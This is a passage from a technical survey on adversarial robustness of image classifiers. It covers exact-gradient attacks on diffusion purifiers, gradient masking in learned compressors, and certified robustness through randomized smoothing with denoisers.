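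Noise at these levels can't completely hide the perturbation. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value makes the image very grainy, but the noise along the direction of the perturbation also has a standard deviation of only 0.25, about a seventh of the perturbation's length. A network that is sensitive to that direction can therefore still respond to the perturbation. Diffusion purification has to work by making the denoiser and the classifier insensitive to it, and only an attack through both can test whether they are.

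Such an attack has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores intermediate values for each step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. The DiffPure paper instead estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards and needs little memory. The paper's reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 relies on this estimate, which is only approximate.

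### Exact gradients from stored images

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient with checkpointing, which trades memory for extra computation:

1. Run the purifier forwards without recording derivatives. At each step, save the current image and the random noise that the step uses.
2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
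3. Load the image and noise saved for the last step, and run that one step again, this time recording derivatives. Multiply the gradient by the step's transposed Jacobian and delete the record.
4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue back to the input.

If step t turns x_t into x_{t−1}, the third stage applies the chain rule one step at a time by computing g_t = J_tᵀ g_{t−1}, where J_t is the Jacobian of step t. Saving the noise is essential because a step with new noise would be a different function with a different Jacobian.

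A CIFAR-10 image occupies about 12 kilobytes, so saving 1,500 of them takes only about 18 megabytes, and Du and colleagues move them off the graphics card. The card holds the record of one step at a time, however many steps the purifier takes. In their test on a 16-gigabyte card, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps of one purifier, while checkpointing handled all 1,500 in about twice the time per step. Where both methods could run, their gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.

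Checkpointing solves the memory problem, but the attack is still slow. With 100 attack steps, 20 random draws per step for EOT and 100 denoising steps per draw, the attack runs 200,000 denoising steps for a single image, then runs them all again during the backward pass. This took about 18 minutes per image on the researchers' hardware, and one full experiment on DiffPure took nine days, so they used 510 CIFAR-10 test images.

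### Results with exact gradients

The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. The exact attack is AutoPGD with checkpointed gradients. Both this attack and BPDA average over 20 random draws. For a 50-run prediction, the system purifies the image 50 times and averages the classifier's scores.

| Purifier | Clean images, 50 runs | BPDA, 50 runs | Exact gradient, 1 run | Exact gradient, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
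| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 76.47% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| energy-based | 85.69% | 49.80% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

DiffPure's accuracy falls from the 70.64% first reported to 42.75%. The original figure came from a single run per prediction, so the fairer comparison is with 45.69%, which is still a drop of 25 points. With 510 images, the sampling error is about four points either way.

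BPDA lowered DiffPure's accuracy far less than the exact gradient did, although it had fully exposed the vulnerability of the near-identity denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues. A diffusion model rebuilds much of an image's fine detail, so treating it as the identity gives poor attack directions. An evaluator who used only BPDA would have concluded that DiffPure loses only seven points of accuracy under attack.

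Du and colleagues also tested a faster method by Lee and Kim, which differentiates through a shortened version of the purifier. It took about four minutes per image and left a score of 50.59%. The attacker's computing time clearly affects the score, but this method produced most of the fall from 70.64% in a fraction of the time.

The energy-based purifier contains a subtler trap. It makes 1,500 small moves towards images with low energy U, where low energy means high probability:

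x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) ∇U(x_k) + η z_k.

The Jacobian of one move is I − (η²/2) ∇²U(x_k), which depends on the second derivative of U. The original purifier's network used an activation function made of two straight pieces, so U is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Every Jacobian is then the identity, so the exact gradient through all 1,500 moves is the same as BPDA's and gives the attacker no advantage.

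Du and colleagues therefore retrained the purifier with a smooth activation function, and the 6.08% is for this retrained version. In their test, the original scored 53.5% under BPDA, close to the smooth version's 49.80%, so the two may be similarly fragile. One could test this directly by computing adversarial examples on the smooth purifier and submitting them to the original.

*DiffBreak*, a 2024 paper by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, attacked diffusion purifiers earlier, and Du and colleagues cite it among the works that improved the gradients of such attacks. Its results are hard to compare with 42.75% because it uses a different limit. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), DiffBreak limits the perceptual distance between the original and altered images, as measured by a neural network, rather than the largest change to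 a pixel. It may therefore succeed on images that are robust at 8/255, so its successes don't lower the bound on accuracy at that limit. Wang and colleagues also rate it as less effective than their own attack at equal perceptual distance, though they have an interest in that comparison.

### Counting the errors of a random system

A random purifier sometimes makes the classifier mislabel a clean image. Suppose this happens on 5% of runs. An attack that checks the classifier's output after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error would then be counted as successful more than 99% of the time, even if its perturbation had no effect.

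Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the final image of each attack and purifying it again many times. When they did the same with DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in the DiffAttack paper. DiffPure's own adjoint attack was even weaker, leaving accuracy at 91.67% on 100 images, so the 70.64% in the original paper probably included many chance errors by the purifier. The approximate gradients had distorted the evaluation even more than the published figures suggest.

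A small test by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, shows the same difference. They attacked a version of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier shortened to nine denoising steps, using 64 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% between the 50th and 100th steps of the attack, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step.

As with randomised ensembles, the lower figure is more relevant for an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly, and the average for one with a single attempt. A system that averages 50 purifications is nearly deterministic, so the two figures nearly agree. In three repeats of the attack on the same 60 images, single-run accuracy ranged from 48% to 58%, and 50-run accuracy from 55% to 58%. But the deployed system would also have to run all 50 purifications to be this stable. Nguyen and colleagues timed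 one DiffPure run on an ImageNet image at about four seconds on a modern graphics card, so 50 runs in a row would take more than three minutes.

### Learned compressors

A learned image compressor is an autoencoder with a quantised code. The encoder turns the image into numbers, the system rounds them to store them in few bits, and the decoder rebuilds the image. Designers need gradients to train these networks, so they replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, which an attacker can also use.

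Training balances the number of bits, the distortion and the realism of the output. Distortion is the distance between each picture and its reconstruction. Realism is how close the distribution of reconstructions is to that of natural images. A compressor with low distortion but little realism might turn foliage into a green blur, while a realistic one fills in plausible leaves that were not in the original.

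Räber and colleagues placed several compressors in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked them on ImageNet. CRDR is a single network with an adjustable realism setting, and HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. For the last column, the attacker trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's derivative.

| Compressor | Clean | Gradients from backbone alone | Compressor's own gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation network |
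|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is an extreme case of gradient masking. An attack using Hyperprior's own gradient reduced accuracy by a hundredth of a point, while an attack using an imitation network broke it entirely. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, after which the first attack did about as well as before.

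CRDR with high realism did best. MRIC, another adjustable compressor, kept 21.98% at high realism and 12.20% at low realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions are harder to attack because they contain fewer of the artefacts that confuse a classifier, and because the invented detail obscures what remains of the perturbation.

Those scores came from only ten PGD steps with the compressor's own gradient. On 5,000 images, more steps lowered them considerably.

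| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 8/255, about three quarters of the high-realism compressor's apparent robustness came from running the attack for too few steps. At 4/255, its accuracy under attack had almost settled at 19.22% by 400 steps. It remained more robust than the low-realism compressor, and its better clean accuracy explains only part of the difference. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, about 31% withstood the longest attack at 4/255 with high realism, compared with about 17% with low realism.

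One of several observations against masking is that accuracy falls almost to zero at larger perturbation limits (ε), as it should when gradients work. Räber and colleagues argue that changing ε doesn't affect masking, so any accuracy that remains at a smaller ε must reflect genuine robustness. This conclusion is too strong, because an attack that follows a partly misleading gradient may still find errors when ε is large but miss them when it is small. The test therefore rules out only severe masking.

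Both compressors make the loss around attacked images about six times rougher. Its measured standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with the low-realism compressor and 0.316 with the high-realism one, so realism doesn't add roughness. The rougher loss would also explain why the attacks need so many steps.

The comparison of attacks provides better evidence, and it is stronger than the published table suggests. At 8/255, a 100-step attack leaves 8.86% accuracy when it uses CRDR's own gradient and 26.64% when it uses the imitation network. The two look about equal in the table because its figure for CRDR's own gradient, 23.92%, comes from an attack that the researchers' settings list as having only ten steps. Since CRDR's own gradient works so much better than its replacements, it can't be badly masked.

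Even so, some masking remains. Taking the gradient at a lower realism setting than the defence used cut accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%. When the system compressed each image several times, the best attack on CRDR differentiated through fewer rounds than the defence ran. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression, accuracy was 67.92% against an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% against one that differentiated through a single round. Räber and some of the same colleagues had earlier recommended repeated compression as a defence, and here they withdraw that claim.

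### Refining the image before compression

Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, add an iterative stage to the compressor. Before encoding, the system shifts each pixel value by up to 0.04 in the direction that makes the image smaller to store and easier to reconstruct. One step is usually enough. They tested the system against BPDA and an "unrolled" attack that differentiates through the refinement exactly.

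The main attack is designed to ruin the reconstruction. On 24 photographs at a limit of 16/255, without refinement, 400 iterations of PGD reduced average quality to 9.90 decibels, a typical error of about 82 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. With refinement, quality was 24.58 decibels under BPDA and 25.00 under the unrolled attack, an error of about 15 steps. The unrolled attack uses the exact gradient but did no better than BPDA, which approximates it. This is some evidence that the gain from refinement doesn't depend on a flawed BPDA attack.

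Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that a compressor, unlike a classifier, can measure its own error and reduce it, because its correct output is the image it received. This ability is of little use in a front end, because the received image includes the perturbation. A compressor that reproduced every input perfectly would be completely robust in their sense, but it would pass the whole perturbation on to the classifier.

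In the one test with classifiers, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 28.1% under a 40-step BPDA attack at 8/255. The attack had to find images that the classifier labels correctly before compression and incorrectly afterwards. An attacker targeting a front end has no reason to meet the first condition and might lower accuracy further without it, so 28.1% is probably a loose upper bound on the system's robust accuracy.

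### A purifier without randomness

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) is iterative, like diffusion purifiers, but fixes the random numbers so that the same input always gives the same output. It uses a network trained to remove Gaussian noise. The method adds noise to a candidate image, denoises it, and measures how far the result is from the candidate. Averaging this distance over the noise gives the reconstruction error R(x; σ), and the purifier searches near the input for the image with the smallest error.

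For small noise, they show that

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ² (‖s(x)‖² + 2 tr ∇s(x)),

where d is the number of pixel values and s is the gradient of the log-density of images. The first term in brackets is smallest where the density is flat, and the second favours places where it curves downwards on all sides. The search therefore tends towards peaks of the density, where Hoang and colleagues expect the classifier to be most reliable. It takes 232 steps, and at each one evaluates the error's gradient at a nearby point where the error is worse, so as to avoid narrow dips that the network's mistakes create. They also trained the classifier on purified images.

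On CIFAR-10, the system correctly classified 85.68% of clean images and 69.08% of images attacked with 20 steps of BPDA at 8/255. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, accuracy was 67.9%. When the purifier could search only two thirds as far from the input, clean accuracy rose to 91.18% but accuracy under attack fell to 48.17%.

Hoang and colleagues call this accuracy reliable because an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its random seeds, can't gain from further knowledge. But the attacker they tested didn't use that knowledge well. Their only white-box attack was BPDA with the identity, and against DiffPure, the same approximation missed adversarial examples that exact gradients found for more than 40% of images. They chose BPDA because the search involves clipping and many optimisation steps. But clipping has an ordinary derivative almost everywhere, and checkpointing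 can handle 232 steps if the attacker also saves the optimiser's state.

The exact gradient might fail as well. If the purifier sends every image in a neighbourhood to the same peak, its output is constant there and its derivative is zero, as with rounding. Small changes then really have no effect, but a slightly larger one may move the image to a peak of another class. Query attacks can find such jumps, and since PurSAMERE is deterministic, no noise would interfere with them. Until someone runs these attacks, 67.9% is a loose upper bound.

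The model that guides a purifier may also be a weak point. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) build a purifier on a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of an image and fills them in from the rest. They found that imperceptible perturbations badly distorted the parts it filled in. They use this sensitivity to detect and undo perturbations, but an attacker could also exploit it.

### Adversarial training as a yardstick

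Adversarial training is an alternative to purifiers that needs no front end. Boytsov and colleagues gave 71.1% as the best RobustBench score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure's 42.75% is 28 points lower, a gap far larger than the sampling error. PurSAMERE comes close to 71.1%, but only under its single approximate attack. Purifiers do have the advantage that they needn't be trained for one kind of perturbation. DiffPure kept 77.65% accuracy under exact-gradient PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5.

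On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a larger network, on 100 images each. Räber and colleagues ran PGD at the same limit on eleven adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, which kept 58% to 71% accuracy. These classifiers are much bigger than a ResNet-50 and the PGD attack was probably short, so the gap overstates the benefit of adversarial training itself.

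Räber and colleagues then put the high-realism compressor in front of the same eleven classifiers. It lowered the accuracy of every one, by four to six points at 4/255. Kim and colleagues had also seen accuracy fall when they put their small autoencoder in front of a PGD-trained backbone on CIFAR-10. These front ends seem to remove some information that a robust classifier needs, and removing the rest seems to help it little.

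Nguyen and colleagues claim a record of 44.23% for NADD on ImageNet at 4/255, ahead of both purifiers and adversarial training. The claim about adversarial training is hard to reconcile with its scores of 58% and above, unless they compared only classifiers of similar size. NADD adds more noise than DiffPure but takes only 29 denoising steps, so an attacker can backpropagate through all of them. They say that NADD doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Yet their conjecture that the extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model" comes close to describing obfuscation.

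### How much the randomness contributes

Fresh noise, like a random choice between models, can provide real protection because a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for another.

Researchers have tested how much diffusion purifiers depend on their random noise by giving it to the attacker in advance. Hoang and colleagues quote such results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two diffusion purifiers kept 16.8% and 4.98% accuracy, and the best version with additional training kept 39.16%. In tests by Du and colleagues, attacks that used exact gradients without knowing the noise left 35% to 43%. The purifiers and procedures differ, so the gap between these figures is not a reliable measure of the noise's effect, but much of the accuracy that diffusion purifiers keep under attack seems to come from the attacker not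 knowing the noise. Hoang and colleagues label the known-noise attack as BPDA. Since BPDA barely harmed DiffPure when the noise was unknown, either knowing the noise makes an enormous difference or the original study used better gradients.

Averaging over many runs makes the individual draws matter less, and DiffPure still kept 42.75% accuracy under attack with 50 runs. This may be partly because the attacker estimated each gradient from only 20 draws. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it would take 80 draws and four times the computation. Averaging over noise can also make a classifier's decisions truly smoother, in which case more draws wouldn't help the attacker. Repeating the attack with 80 draws, even on just 100 images, would help distinguish between these explanations.

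Wang and colleagues attacked front ends without using their gradients. They computed adversarial examples on one diffusion purifier with few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation, then submitted them to eight other front ends, including blurring, JPEG and several diffusion purifiers, all in front of the same classifier. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on average on 80.4% of the images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. The easier targets may raise that average, and an attacker who doesn't know the classifier would do worse. But the targets' randomness, number of steps and rounding gave little protection on average, because the attack didn't have to differentiate through them.

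## Denoisers whose robustness can be proved

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. This makes it possible to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label, even for very large networks. A denoiser can clean the copies before classification without affecting the proof, and it makes the vote much more accurate.

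### The vote and its radius

Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. With a front end f and a backbone h, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P[h(f(x + η)) = c] is largest.

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

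R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25, the radius R is then about 0.58.

The proof looks for the worst function that fits the known facts. Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about the composite model is that it gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud. The shift does the most damage if that label covers the points that lose the most probability, which lie furthest back along the direction of δ. In this worst case, the label fills everything behind a flat boundary that is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After a shift of length r, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the cloud's new centre,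 so the label keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is more than one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the winning class's probability from 99% to 63% at worst, so the class would still win.

The argument doesn't use gradients and holds for any function, even a random or discontinuous one, so gradient masking can't inflate the radius. For example, the front end f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) misleads PGD. Its wavelength is about 0.013, and noise with σ = 0.25 spreads the copies over dozens of wavelengths, so the vote depends on the front end's average behaviour.

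### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class. Then they classify new copies, usually 100,000, count the votes for that class, and calculate a lower confidence limit for p from the count. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. With their settings, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% for each image.

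Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small risk of sampling error, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. A larger σ raises this maximum but makes the copies harder to classify.

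### What the radius means in the maximum norm

Most of the attacks on front ends limit the change to each pixel value, but this guarantee limits the L2 length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 length about 55.4 times that amount. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers changes of up to about 2.7/255 in every value. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, three times the radius.

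For larger images, the conversion gives a smaller change per value. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only a third of a brightness step. It also covers larger changes to a few values, such as changing 100 of them by 12 of the 255 steps. An image may also be robust beyond its certified radius, but the proof doesn't establish whether it is.

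### Adding a denoiser

The theorem applies to any classifier, but an ordinary one mislabels most noisy copies, so p is too low to give a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. On ImageNet, at radius 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, well below the 52% of a classifier trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, at radius 0.25, it raised certified accuracy from 7% to 56%, close to the 59% of a classifier trained on noisy images.

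Salman and colleagues' best denoisers on CIFAR-10 were trained to preserve the classifier's label rather than the pixels. The loss compares the classifier's output on the denoised copy with its label for the clean image, much like the loss in Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers with substitute classifiers, without access to the one they were defending, and still certified 31% accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. They used such denoisers to protect four commercial image-recognition services whose weights they couldn't see.

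The guided denoiser failed as soon as the attacker computed gradients through it. The denoisers of Salman and colleagues have an easier task, because they only have to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds, not the attacker's perturbation. The attacker can't change the distribution of that noise.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

A better denoiser improves the vote, and diffusion models are very good at removing Gaussian noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without training either. The method uses the diffusion step t at which (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ_t to match the diffusion model's training data, and runs that model once to estimate the clean image.

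On 1,000 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result for any method. Part of the gain came from the classifier, which was much larger than a ResNet-50 and had seen extra training data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues better separated the denoiser's effect from the classifier's by also testing a classifier trained only on that dataset. With this classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 70.6%, compared with 56% for Salman and colleagues. The denoiser therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two groups' classifiers also differed.

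Running the diffusion model once usually worked better than the full sequence of random denoising steps, which produces sharper pictures but adds details that may belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps add noise and make predictions more variable. Randomness seems to be the main problem, because a deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better than a single step in Carlini and colleagues' tests. With σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

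### Results since 2022

Later work has mostly adapted the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. If the added noise is σz and the diffusion model estimates it as σẑ, the denoised image is

x + σ(z − ẑ),

so an error in the estimate matters more at higher noise levels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use gradients to find noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading, then train the classifier on those images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) takes the opposite precaution and leaves denoised images that no longer look like the right class out of part of the training.

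Training against gradient attacks led the front end of Boytsov and colleagues to mask its gradients. The same training doesn't carry that risk here, because the certificate counts the classifier's votes on copies of the input with fresh random noise, and training that only masked the gradients wouldn't increase that count.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at the best noise level for each L2 radius. The second row is a classifier without a front end, the third is the system that leaves out misleading images, and the fourth is Hedayatnia and colleagues' system.

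| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published diffusion model and classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder (2022) | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% |
| Diffusion model, misleading images left out (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Diffusion model, hardest noise used in training (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The 2025 figures are the highest at radii 0.5 and 1.5, but they come from 100 test images and have a standard error of more than four percentage points, so they don't establish an improvement over the best system of 2022. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has hardly changed in three years. The gains for diffusion denoisers are clearer at larger radii.

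*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses a different weakness, the use of one noise level σ for all images. A low σ can't certify large radii, and a high σ reduces accuracy at small ones. The system chooses σ for each image, which could let an attacker change the choice. A second smoothed classifier therefore chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby inputs. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

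The method spreads certified accuracy over more radii but doesn't have the highest accuracy at each one. On CIFAR-10, it certified 45.27% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49.46% for a diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5. At radius 1.75, it certified 8.83%, while the fixed system certified none. A radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, so 8.83% is also a certified accuracy for the usual maximum-norm limit. The best adversarially trained classifier keeps 71.1% accuracy under attack at that limit, but without a proof.

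*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures, including 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3. These radii limit the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), which is a weaker guarantee than an L2 radius of the same size. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linearised network. The original theorem holds for any function, but a radius calculated from a linear approximation is only as reliable as the approximation, unless the method bounds the error. A linear approximation usually comes from the network's derivatives, so a front end with misleading derivatives could make the radius unreliable.

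### Denoising masked autoencoders

In *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (2022), the source of the table's second row, Wu, Ye and colleagues used an autoencoder to train the classifier itself. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures, hid three quarters of each picture's patches, and trained an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the clean original. Then they replaced the decoder with a classification layer and trained the combined model on labeled noisy pictures.

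In the finished system, the encoder receives each noisy copy directly, with no front end to clean the image for a separate classifier. The system still adds noise and takes a majority vote, so the same theorem applies. The design resembles Kim and colleagues' network, which also puts a classification layer on an encoder, but Wu and colleagues can prove a robustness radius for theirs.

Their system has 304 million parameters, compared with 857 million for the diffusion model and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, and had higher certified accuracy at every radius in the table. It needed far more task-specific training, so a front end is still useful to someone who can't retrain the classifier. But a separate cleaning stage isn't necessary for high certified accuracy, and it doesn't always help. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues on MNIST, their own system, which uses a denoiser,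 certified 95.4% of digits at radius 0.25, while the best methods without one certified 99%. At radius 1.25, their system certified 92.0% and the best methods without a denoiser certified 88.3%.

### What the certificate vindicates

The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so it would hold even if the denoiser returned its input unchanged or masked its gradients. The certified radius might then be small or zero, however. The denoiser helps by raising p, the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, which increases the radius and the certified accuracy.

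A denoiser that processes the image once, with no added noise, has no such guarantee. Setting σ to zero in the formula gives a radius of zero, however accurate the denoiser is. One of the denoisers Salman and colleagues used was DnCNN, the same design that Boytsov and colleagues trained to mask gradients. The proofs cover DnCNN only when it is used with noise and a vote. They therefore don't support earlier claims for autoencoders such as MagNet's reformer or the one Kim and colleagues tested.

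The certificates don't show that the denoiser removes adversarial perturbations either. Part of a perturbation may pass through it and change many of the votes, and the certificate can still hold if the right class keeps its majority. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure also add noise, but their reported accuracies were measured under attack, not certified by a vote.

### The costs

Each vote requires running both the denoiser and the classifier. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre graphics card, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies and needed 14 seconds per image with a fixed noise level, or 23 seconds when the system chose the level. Fewer copies are enough to predict a label without certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction from 100 copies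 in 0.15 seconds, using a ResNet-50 without a denoiser.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, their system abstained more often with smaller samples: 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the right class with barely more than half the probability, and a limited sample then can't establish which class is most probable. The certificate guarantees that the right class remains the most probable within the radius, but not that the system gives an answer.

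The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 88.6% accuracy on its own, but the smoothed system had 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1. The larger radii require more noise, and therefore bring many more errors on clean images.

*LipNeXt* (2026) considers the remaining chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1%, unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering it requires a larger number of noisy copies. *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. This gives a guarantee without random sampling but requires a specially designed classifier, whereas a denoiser with a majority vote can protect an existing one.
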